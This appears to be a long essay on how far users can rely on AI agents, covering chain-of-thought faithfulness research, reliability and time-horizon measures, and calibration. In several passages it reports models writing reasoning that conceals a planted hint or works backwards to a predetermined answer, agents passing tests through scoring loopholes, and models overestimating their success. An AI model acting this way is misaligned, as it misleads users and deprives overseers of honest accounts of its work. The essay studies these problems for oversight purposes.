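Suppose, as an invented example, that the model gives the hinted option a probability of 10% in the original set-up. Adding only the hint raises this to 35%, so the direct effect is 25 points. Pasting in only the hint-influenced reasoning raises it from 10% to 40%, so the indirect effect is 30 points. In the real experiments, the professor hint had an indirect effect reliably above zero for every small model on every dataset, even though the reasoning didn't mention the professor. This effect was often about as large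 as the direct effect. With metadata hints, the direct effect was generally larger, and for Qwen-3-32B the indirect effect was negative.

So the text helped produce the answer. But a one-sided argument for the professor's answer that never mentioned the professor would also have a large indirect effect. That reasoning would satisfy causal dependence but fail completeness, and it would mislead anyone who wanted to know why the model picked that side. Pasting reasoning into a prompt that didn't produce it is also somewhat artificial, so we can be more confident that each effect exists than about how large it is.

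The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that incomplete reasoning can be informative, and they recommend keeping it for communication and monitoring. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that every chain is faithful. The two sides disagree mainly about how bad an omission is, which depends on what the reader wants to know. The analyst can do without an account of the agent's arithmetic, but she needs to know that her own hopeful remark influenced its choice of months, whether leaving that out is called unfaithful or incomplete.

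Barez and colleagues defend expecting a model's written reasoning to match its computation, even though people also give reasons that weren't their real ones. They say that in critical fields others can check a person's account against documents and cross-examine them, and that people don't normally undergo training that separates their thoughts from their words. Developers may accidentally train a model in a way that does this.

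### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also look at a model's activations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used attribution graphs, which trace how internal features contribute to an output. As Barez and colleagues recount, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly with features that work like a lookup table for sums such as "something near 36" plus "something near 60". When asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one.

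The model gave that description afterwards, on request, and didn't need it to reach the answer. The case is a good reason for the analyst not to trust what an agent says, when asked afterwards, about why it chose the sensors. It is weaker evidence about reasoning that an agent writes while making a decision, although people often cite it against chain of thought.

Lindsey's other example is closer to that. A trigonometry problem included a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, a value that leads to 4. The attribution graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the hinted answer to get the 0.8. The written derivation reversed that order, and a reader who couldn't check the cosine would have no way to know.

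These are individual cases, and this kind of tracing scales poorly. Researchers who test a graph by altering activations also risk changing more than they intended, because the computation is widely distributed.

In a July 2026 paper on "verbalizable representations", Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, a newer method that could offer wider coverage. For each layer, it estimates the average effect, across ordinary text, of a small change in the internal state on the model's final-layer states at that position and later ones. It then converts the result into a list of words that the state makes the model more likely to produce. If the bus-lane agent wrote about coverage while the lens showed words like "first" and "top", that would be a reason to be suspicious of its written reasoning.

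In October, Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, used the lens to compare internal states with visible text. They tracked which words the lens produced at each layer as the reasoning progressed, then trained a simple classifier to separate faithful from unfaithful chains. Its balanced accuracy averaged 0.749 with activations from one model and 0.737 with another, where guessing scores 0.5. Judges that read only the text averaged about 0.58 and 0.50 on the same five datasets. Words about the given material and about checking lasted longer in the faithful chains, while words about explaining and reporting dominated early in the unfaithful ones.

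This result doesn't quite show that faithfulness is visible in the activations and mostly invisible in the text. Wang's team took chains written by ten or more different models, fed them to two small models, and recorded the small models' activations. For most of the data, the activations therefore come from a model processing another model's reasoning, not from the model that produced it. The text-only judges were also small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and a stronger judge might do better.

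The labels raise another problem. In one of the two benchmarks, a chain counts as faithful if it admits relying on a planted hint, so the classifier's results depend on the disputed question of what it means when a chain omits the hint. The other, *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), uses expert annotators and defines post-hoc reasoning as steps that a model constructs to justify a predetermined answer. It defines a spurious chain as one that looks coherent but has no causal link to the question or the answer. Both definitions are about causes, which annotators have to infer from the text.

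The lens is an average over generic text, so it may misrepresent an unusual state. It can also only show what single words in the model's vocabulary can express.

### Text written after the answer is settled

A model might also reach an answer early and keep writing. Siddharth Boppana and colleagues (2026) call this performative reasoning in *Reasoning Theater*. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that make predictions from a model's activations. According to Young, the probes showed that models often reach an answer early in the chain and that the later text plays little part in computing it.

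Even if a probe can predict the final answer from the activations at some point, that doesn't prove the model has settled on it. The probe may not distinguish a strong leaning from a final decision, and the model might still have changed its answer if it had found an error while writing the rest of its reasoning. An agent that favours the sensors at once and then spends a page checking the alternatives may only be pretending to deliberate, or it may be testing its first view as a careful analyst would.

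In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the influence of each reasoning step without looking inside the model. They took a finished chain of thought, restarted the model 50 times from each point in it, and recorded the share of runs that reached the same final answer. A step's importance is the change in that share when the step is added. They called a step consequential if they could be 95% sure that it changed the share by more than 10 percentage points.

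In one geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences questioning whether it had made a mistake, and they look almost equally important on the page. The first, about the problem set-up, didn't change the chance of the model reaching its eventual answer. The second, about the coordinates of point A, raised that chance from about 52% to 94% because the model had found a sign error.

Consequential steps were rare, making up about 2% of the total for the smallest model with its thinking mode off. Du's team then asked other language models to identify these steps from the text. The best ready-made judge scored about one-ninth of the achievable ceiling on the main test set. Judges that the team trained for this task did much better, but mainly on chains that ended in a wrong answer. They reached about half the ceiling on those chains, compared with 10% to 20% on chains that ended in a correct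 answer.

So the text shows more about where a failed solution went wrong than about what made a good one work. Some of the judges' success with wrong solutions probably came easily, since the influential step was often the one that stated the answer. The finding is also less useful to the analyst than it might be, because she doesn't know in advance whether her report is one of the failures. Du's judges were models reading mathematics by small Qwen3 models, so a transport analyst reading about bus data could do better or worse.

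A score of zero on Du and colleagues' measure of importance means that a step was either predictable or useless, and only uselessness would be a reason not to read it. When they restart the model from an early point, it writes new reasoning. If it nearly always writes a good calculation, any particular calculation scores zero, even though the model could not answer without one. Du and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of a logical expression that a strong model evaluates correctly every time.

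They also ran a version of the hint test in which the model judged who was in the wrong in everyday disputes. Without a hint, 58% of responses contained at least one consequential step. With a hint, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. The hint seems to have fixed the answer before the reasoning began, and no step added much, even those that mentioned the hint.

### What the analyst can conclude from the text

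The analyst can safely use the reasoning to find problems. If it includes a plan to drop every trip over an hour, she can check the code for that filter without needing to know whether the reasoning faithfully reported the agent's motives.

She can also assess the reasoning as an argument. Barez and colleagues discuss a medical system that reaches a diagnosis by copying similar cases and then explains it from the textbook. The explanation is unfaithful, but a doctor can still use it to check the diagnosis. Similarly, the agent's claim that ticket data leave out drivers is true or false regardless of why the agent made it. This works less well when the agent had many defensible options. There might be a reasonable argument for each choice of months, and she can't tell from the argument that the agent would have defended whichever months made the lanes look good.

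Reading the agent's report is not enough to establish a claim about causes, such as "the agent chose the sensors because of their coverage". Someone has to change the coverage, run the agent again and see whether the choice changes. Reading also can't support the claim that nothing else influenced the agent, which is the claim that would justify relying on the report without further checks.

It is not yet known how much the omissions matter in work like hers, but an operator could test this directly. The operator would give a current agent the bus-lane request several hundred times, shuffling the search results and sometimes adding a remark that the scheme seems to be working. Comparing the runs would show whether the order or the remark changed which data the agent chose. The operator would also record the agent's activations as it wrote and alter them to confirm the cause. The operator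 would then give some transport analysts only the final report and others the report with the raw reasoning, and ask both groups to predict what the agent would do if the search results came in a different order or the remark were missing.

If the analysts who had the reasoning predicted much better, Zaman and Srivastava would be right that incomplete text can still convey what drove a decision. If they predicted no better, or were only more confident, the text would not serve the analyst's purpose. None of the experiments above combines a realistic agent task, the agent's own activations and human readers.

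## The case for going by the track record

The analyst may not need to know why the agent chose the roadside sensors if she knows that reports like this one are nearly always right. She already relies on weather forecasts that way. On this view, the agent's track record is enough to justify relying on it.

### Reliability without insight

Philosophers developed this argument for computer simulations, which run through far more steps than anyone could check. If scientists had to check every step before believing a result, they could never justifiably believe one. Durán and Formanek (2018) reject that requirement in *Grounds for trust*. They propose computational reliabilism, which adapts Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs.

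In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next cup will be good too, which isn't true if a bad machine made it by luck. Similarly, the analyst can learn little from one correct bus-lane report unless it came from a process that would usually get such reports right.

Ordinary process reliabilism doesn't require a believer to know that the process behind the belief is reliable. Durán and Formanek think scientists should have to give reasons for trusting a program, and they name four sources of such reasons. Scientists can test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements. They can also check whether differently built models agree, look at how similar methods have worked or failed in the past, and draw on expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider a rather weak source by itself. A language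 model doesn't implement a set of equations that someone could check it against, so the case for relying on an agent depends more on measured results and history.

Durán's later paper *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and argues that reliability is more than a track record. A reliable system must be disposed to give right answers across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet. Durán also warns against treating accuracy as sufficient. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on ID photos to classify faces as criminal or non-criminal, and reported a score of about 95%. Durán argues that this score gives nobody a reason to believe that a particular person is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions that a face doesn't show. Similarly, an agent could have an excellent record of matching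 an answer key that wrongly credits bus lanes with an effect caused by roadworks ending.

Medicine is the most persuasive precedent for relying on results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before they understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials disproved the theory. A hospital that picks a less accurate diagnostic system because it gives reasons for its diagnoses may harm patients, and those reasons may still be wrong.

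But a good record supports only the use that someone has tested. One neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as low-risk, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and they did well there. The ranking was accurate for patients who received the usual care, but using it to decide who could go without that care would have been dangerous. Similarly, an agent's record of reliably measuring whether journeys got shorter doesn't show that it can tell whether the lanes were the cause, or whether the city should build more of them.

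### What to measure

A success rate is the obvious first measure, but it doesn't show how consistently an agent succeeds on a given task. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of runs. Agent A always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while Agent B has a 60% chance of success on every task. If the operator runs each task five times, A succeeds every time on 60% of the tasks, and B on only about 8% (0.6⁵).

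This measure is called pass^*k*, the chance that *k* runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. The similar-looking pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. Here pass@5 is 60% for A and 99% for B. B is better for someone who can recognise a good answer, since they can run it several times and keep the best result. The analyst can't recognise one, so she is better off with A, provided the operator knows which tasks it fails and warns her about them.

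Rabanser and colleagues built a set of such measures based on how engineers assess aircraft and nuclear plants. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 GAIA tasks they used involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used only the 26 of its 50 airline tasks that earlier researchers had found to be free of errors.

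Outcome consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task across five runs. Agent A scores 1 and Agent B scores 0.04. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the score means little without the success rate.

To measure robustness, they reworded the instructions, changed the format of data and tools, and made tools fail at random 20% of the time. The score is the success rate under the changed conditions divided by the ordinary success rate, capped at 1. An agent whose success rate falls from 70% to 56% when someone rephrases its tasks scores 0.8. After every task, they also asked the agent how confident it was, to see whether its failures were predictable. They scored safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

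Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, although accuracy rose a lot. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, which is closer to the analyst's kind of work. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to choose similar kinds of actions each time but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. Agents' confidence generally came to match their success more closely, but on GAIA they got no better at telling their successes from their failures. The newest models broke the rules of τ-bench less often.

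Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent capable enough never to fail would be reliable, but say that current agents are far from that. That seems right, although the slow rise in their combined score doesn't mean that users have seen little progress. They designed the score to separate reliability from accuracy, so an agent can fail much less often than its predecessor and score about the same. The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one set of surrounding software for each.

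How good a track record has to be depends on what happens to the output. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, unpredictable failures on one task in ten may be tolerable when a person reviews the agent's work, but not when the agent acts alone.

### How many successes are enough

If the operator has run the agent 300 times without a failure, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. This follows from what statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. One failure among the 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

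The rule assumes that the runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not fully independent evidence about other tasks. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the model either always succeeded or always failed. They would have expected about 60% if the runs were independent. So if the operator's 300 clean runs were 60 tasks repeated five times each, they could provide little more evidence than 60 runs, which would put the limit near 5%.

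The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed a failure. An operator who counts a run as a success because the user didn't complain will miss most silent defects. When the operator switches to a new model, the old runs become weaker evidence because the new model may fail at different things.

### Why long tasks fail

Small error rates compound over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the result, it completes a 100-step task correctly only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). But if it notices and repairs four out of five of its mistakes, the effective error rate falls to 0.2% per step, and it completes the task correctly 82% of the time.

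Voting can help even more. Suppose that a system makes three independent attempts at each step, each with a 99% chance of being right, and takes the majority answer. Suppose also that this answer is wrong only if at least two attempts are wrong. The chance that the majority is right is then 0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01, or 99.97%. Over 100 steps, the success rate is 97%.

But attempts by the same model are rarely independent. If half of the errors have a cause shared by all three attempts, such as an ambiguous column name, voting can't remove them, and the success rate over 100 steps is only about 60%. For the bus lanes, the model might choose the sensor data in all three attempts because it came first in the search results.

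Mistakes within a single run can also depend on each other. Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. The models had a list of words with a number for each, and at every turn they had to look up some words and add their numbers to a running total. The team edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes. Models, even larger ones, made more new mistakes when they saw more old ones, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this problem. For a model with this weakness, the 37% figure could be too optimistic on a long task, because the error rate would rise after the first mistake.

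In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues avoided this problem in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. The team asked a model for one move at a time and gave it only the information required for that move, so its input never included a long history of its own errors. They threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, and kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

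The required lead grows slowly with the length of the task. If each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, the right answer is the first to lead by *k* votes with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ). At *p* = 99%, a required lead of three votes would give a 34% chance of completing all the moves without an error, and a lead of four would give a 99% chance.

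This impressive result came from carrying out a known procedure. The team supplied the strategy for solving the puzzle, and every position had one correct next move. The result supports voting on steps like converting dates or counting bus trips, but it is much weaker evidence that voting helps in deciding what to count.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR describes an agent's record with a time horizon. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The 80% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, and is always shorter.

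Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of how an agent's success rate relates to task length. Suppose the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human. Its success rate then falls with task length the way a radioactive substance decays over time, and its half-life is its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

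Under this model, the horizon for a success rate *p* is ln(*p*)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. That multiplier is 0.32 for an 80% success rate, about one-seventh for 90%, and about one-seventieth for 99%. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that all have to go right, and that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes.

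In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an estimated 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours. If the failure rate were constant, as Ord's ratio assumes, the 80% horizon would be at least 5 hours. So someone who used the ratio to decide which jobs to hand over would have expected too much of the model.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the first figure is only a lower bound. The tasks are also easier for agents than much real work. Ord notes that in METR's original suite a program could score every task, no other agents were involved, and limits on resources were loose. The analyst therefore can't leave an agent with a 16-hour horizon alone with two days of work and expect a sound report, since even on METR's tasks of that length it would succeed only about half the time.

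In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew his hypothesis and concluded that an agent's failure rate falls as it gets further into a task. If he is right, an agent that has worked for a few hours without failing would be less likely to fail in the next hour than it was in the first.

However, Zhao shows that a curve of success against task length can't establish this. As an invented example, suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on hard tasks and 10 hours on easy ones, and the test has equal numbers of each. Its average success rate is 72% on one-hour tasks and 29% on eight-hour tasks. With a single constant failure rate, an agent that completed 72% of one-hour tasks would complete only 7% of eight-hour tasks. The agent seems to become less likely to fail the longer it works, but its failure rate never changes within any task. The curve looks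 this way because nearly all the long tasks it completes are easy ones. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

Repeated runs can help test whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant within each task, a model is exactly as likely to complete a one-hour task twice as to complete a two-hour task once. If two successes on the one-hour task are more likely, the failure rate must be higher in the second hour of the long task than in the first. Zhao applied this test to METR's data. For five leading models in the older of two data releases, the results suggested that the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised view. In the newer release, the result depended on where the human times came from. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise.

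Zhao says that the test rests on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, such as that long tasks vary no more in difficulty than short ones. A rising rate might also mean only that, as tasks get longer, they get harder faster for agents than for people. The shape of the curve is best treated as unknown for now.

This matters most to people who need high reliability. If we treat Mythos Preview's 16-hour figure as exact, Ord's original model gives a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. The type of curve that METR fits, drawn through the 16-hour and 3-hour figures, gives less than 4 minutes. Neither number is a sound basis for planning, because both extrapolate far beyond what METR measured. An operator who needs 99% reliability has to test for it directly on many short tasks.

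The horizon is also shorter if the agent has to succeed every time. According to Zhao, Alfredo Merlet Echavarría found that the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of its runs was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon.

### The record depends on the scoring

Someone has to decide what counts as a success, and that choice can change an agent's track record even when the agent stays the same. In June 2026, METR's time horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored the runs, and METR said the figures were not robust.

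Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tests, but in 20 of those passes it exploited a loophole in the scoring program instead of doing the work. Its success rate is 80% if the evaluator counts those runs as successes, 60% if they count as failures, and 75% if they are thrown out. The 60% figure is the most relevant to an analyst who wants a sound report, since she has no use for one that only satisfies a scoring program. Someone estimating what the agent could do without cheating might prefer 75%, but that figure would be too high if the agent cheated mainly on tasks it couldn't do.

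Faulty answer keys can make an agent look worse than it is. When Rabanser and colleagues compared all 50 airline tasks in τ-bench with the 26 that had no known errors, accuracy was significantly higher on the clean tasks. The agents also seemed less overconfident, because the faulty keys had marked correct answers wrong when the agents were sure of them. Flawed test suites and model judges can distort a record in either direction.

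A claim that an agent is "95% reliable" is nearly useless to an analyst unless the operator also says what the tasks were, who or what judged the results, and how it treated runs that passed in the wrong way.

### Which past cases count?

The most serious objection to relying on a record is that an open-ended task doesn't belong to any obvious class of past cases. The bus-lane request is a data analysis, a transport study, a policy recommendation, and a question from a particular city about lanes that opened around the time some roadworks finished. The agent may have a different success rate in each of these classes, and the request doesn't determine which rate to use. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, and in debates about reliabilism they call a version of it the generality problem.

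Narrowing the class makes the cases more relevant but leaves fewer of them. Suppose the agent succeeded in 92% of 2,000 data analyses, but in only 3 of 5 evaluations of bus lanes. The 92% figure is precise but may be irrelevant. The bus lane record is relevant, but with only five cases, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

*Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty as a gap between the mix of situations in a benchmark and the mix an agent meets in use. The gap can be large even if every test result is accurate. An agent that succeeds on 95% of tidy tasks and 60% of messy ones would score about 92% on a benchmark where nine in ten tasks are tidy. If it worked for a city where only three in ten are tidy, it would succeed on about 71%.

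Their remedy is to divide possible situations by features such as the type of task, the tools and the severity of the consequences, and then sample them according to how common or dangerous they are. This is sensible for an operator with thousands of similar users, but it requires some idea of what people will ask, which is hard to get when each request is unusual. It also helps only if the operator chooses the features that matter. If the operator never thought of roadworks, reweighting the test cases will not add them.

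A system with a good record in one place can also prove unreliable in another. Durán gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local doctors' judgement. He suggests that some algorithms are reliable only locally. Similarly, an agent that works well with one city's sensor data may do badly with another's, where a faulty sensor might record a zero instead of leaving a gap.

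The best reply is that a new task can consist mostly of familiar steps. The agent may never have evaluated these lanes, but it has probably fetched data from the city's database and joined tables many times. Those steps have a natural class of past cases, and often a right answer. An operator can have the agent join thousands of pairs of tables with known results and count how often rows go missing. The same kind of test works for converting dates or checking whether a quoted sentence appears in a source. The rule of three then applies to each kind of step, and voting can improve accuracy on the steps where errors are independent.

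This reply works for perhaps half of the analyst's task. Fetching and cleaning the data, running a specified calculation and copying a reference accurately all recur in much the same form. Choosing a comparison that separates the effect of the lanes from that of the roadworks recurs less exactly, although an operator could still test the agent's choices on past schemes whose effects researchers have studied well. A good record on each step also doesn't guarantee that the steps fit together. The agent might clean the bus data perfectly and analyse it correctly, but still compare a school term with a school holiday.

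The track record is least useful for interpreting a request. Even if 95% of other users meant bus trips when they wrote "journeys", this analyst may have meant something else, and then the agent will answer the wrong question however reliably it carries out the later steps. It can avoid that by asking her what she meant before it starts.

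## The case for taking the model's own word

A colleague who wasn't sure what the analyst meant by "journeys" would ask her. When he handed in his report, he might mention that the sensors had gaps in March and that he hadn't looked up the costs. She would probably believe him without reading his notes or checking how often his past reports were right. She could rely on an agent in the same way if it told her what it did, what it was unsure of and where it failed.

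The agent can warn the analyst about problems in this particular report, which a success rate for a whole class of tasks can't identify. The agent has also processed every file and error message in the run, more than the analyst will ever read, and asking it takes almost no effort.

### Why people can believe experts

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that someone can be justified in believing a claim without having the evidence for it, if she has good reason to think someone else does. He discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have produced the result alone. If each of them had to check all the others' work first, nobody would be entitled to believe the result.

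Hardwig argues in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991) that an expert whose word we rely on must be truthful, know her subject, work carefully, and not deceive herself about how much she knows. An AI agent could be truthful and still fail the last requirement by sincerely reporting that its analysis is sound when it isn't.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could tell which experts to believe. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, their interests and biases, their track records, appraisals by people qualified to judge them, and agreement from other experts.

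Some of this evidence is weaker for an agent. A novice can learn a little from how smoothly an expert answers a critic, but a language model writes fluently whether or not it is right. Goldman also pointed out that agreement is weak evidence when everyone got their opinion from the same source, and ten copies of one model are an extreme case. Unlike a contractor who hopes to build more bus lanes, the agent has no stake in them, but its training may have rewarded answers that people liked. Appraisals and track records, which don't depend on what the agent writes about itself, carry over best from experts to agents.

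People also have reasons for honesty that an agent lacks. A colleague who hides a mistake may lose his reputation or his job. An agent has neither to lose, though its developer may lose customers. So the case for believing the agent depends on how the developer trained it and on tests of whether the training worked.

### What developers ask of their models

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans and colleagues distinguished an honest system, which asserts only what it believes, from a truthful one, which avoids asserting falsehoods. Because outsiders can't easily establish what an AI system believes, they proposed holding AI systems to truthfulness. They suggested starting with "negligent falsehoods", statements that a system of its time should have been able to recognise as too likely to be false. If the agent credits the bus lanes with an effect that came from the roadworks ending, it breaks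 this standard even if it is sincere, because current models can recognise that problem. But someone must establish what is true before enforcing the standard, and the bus-lane question has no known correct answer to check against.

Developers publish similar norms. Anthropic's constitution, released in January 2026, asks its Claude models to be honest about what they did and didn't do, how confident they are and what mistakes they made. OpenAI's Model Spec, its rulebook for model behaviour, also tells models to express uncertainty where it matters. These documents describe what the companies are training for, so they are weak evidence of what a given model does.

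### Does stated confidence match results?

Model calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose an operator has checked 100 claims from an agent's past reports, each made with a stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | Claims | Right | Share right | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 7.3 |
| 80% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 10.0 |
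| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 4.8 |
| All (average 82%) | 100 | 70 | 70% | 22.1 |

The agent is overconfident by 12 percentage points overall, and well calibrated only when it states 60%. The last column gives the Brier score, the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong. A claim made with 95% confidence scores 0.0025 if right and 0.9025 if wrong. Lower is better, and this agent scores 0.221. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes.

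An agent that attached 70% to every claim would score 0.21, slightly better, and would be perfectly calibrated. But it wouldn't help the analyst decide which claims to check. For that she needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence on right claims than on wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right claim has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The always-70% agent scores 0.5, no better than chance, and the agent in the table scores about 0.6.

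An operator who has checked enough of an agent's claims can correct its calibration, for example by showing users "80%" whenever the agent writes "95%". But relabelling can't separate wrong claims from right ones that carry the same number. The lack of progress in discrimination on GAIA is therefore discouraging. Rabanser and colleagues found that some of the newest models did worse at it than earlier ones. Recent models, Anthropic's in particular, are better calibrated, but that doesn't make up for the lack of progress in discrimination.

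### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute hallucinations largely to how developers train and grade models. The team, mostly from OpenAI, asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Part of their explanation is about pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

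Later training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns 0, so guessing scores better on average whenever it has any chance of being right. Of the ten popular benchmarks the team examined, nine graded answers only as right or wrong, and the tenth gave only partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

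Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns it on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At a 50% threshold an error costs one point, at 75% it costs three, and at 90% it costs nine. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Suppose the bus-lane agent is 60% sure that the lanes shortened journeys. At the 75% threshold, a firm "yes" would earn it 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 points, so it should write that it doesn't know. At 80% it would expect 0.2 points and should answer.

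The team wants this scoring in the mainstream benchmarks that developers compete on, because a few separate hallucination tests wouldn't outweigh them. A peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues), appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. OpenAI's summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that hallucinations are avoidable in principle because a model can always abstain.

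That is true of a question with one answer, but it is harder to apply to a report. Under the theory, a response is an error if it contains any falsehood. A report with 40 independent claims, each 98% likely to be right, would be free of errors only 45% of the time, so an agent that applied a 75% threshold to the whole report would never submit it. The analyst would want the threshold applied to each claim, with a higher one for the claims the recommendation depends on.

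The theory also leaves out misunderstandings. Kalai and colleagues mention a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. Nothing in the question and answer shows the error. "Journeys" is ambiguous in the same way, so an agent could be rightly confident about bus times while answering a question the analyst didn't ask.

### Asking agents whether they will succeed

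Penalties for errors only help if the model can estimate its chance of being right. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested this ability by offering each model a series of nine contracts for small programming tasks. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if its code worked and lost $1 if it didn't. The team chose tasks so that each model could do about half of them, and told it the result of each contract it took.

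The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they took on too much work. Some, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models, became more selective after a few losses and made more money, mostly because they accepted fewer contracts and only slightly because they chose better ones. Even with evidence that it failed half the time, every model still predicted success more than half the time. A scoring rule with a 75% threshold would not have stopped a model that estimated its chance of success at 90% when it was 50%, though training on that rule might have improved the estimate.

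For longer agent tasks, the clearest figures come from Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They had three models attempt 100 software repairs, each requiring changes to several files. Fresh copies of the same model estimated the chance of success at different points. The first copy saw only the task and the existing code, another saw the finished repair, and a third saw the finished repair and was told to look for bugs before giving a number.

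| Model | Actual success | Forecast before | Forecast after | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Seeing the repair didn't help the models tell good work from bad. AUROC was 0.51 to 0.58 for the ordinary review and slightly higher, 0.53 to 0.64, for forecasts made beforehand. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance, but the forecasts scored higher for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible repair draws attention away from what makes the task hard. In one case, the advance forecast gave a 45% chance of success because the agent would need to know the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewer found the finished code sensible and raised the chance to 82%, but the code failed.

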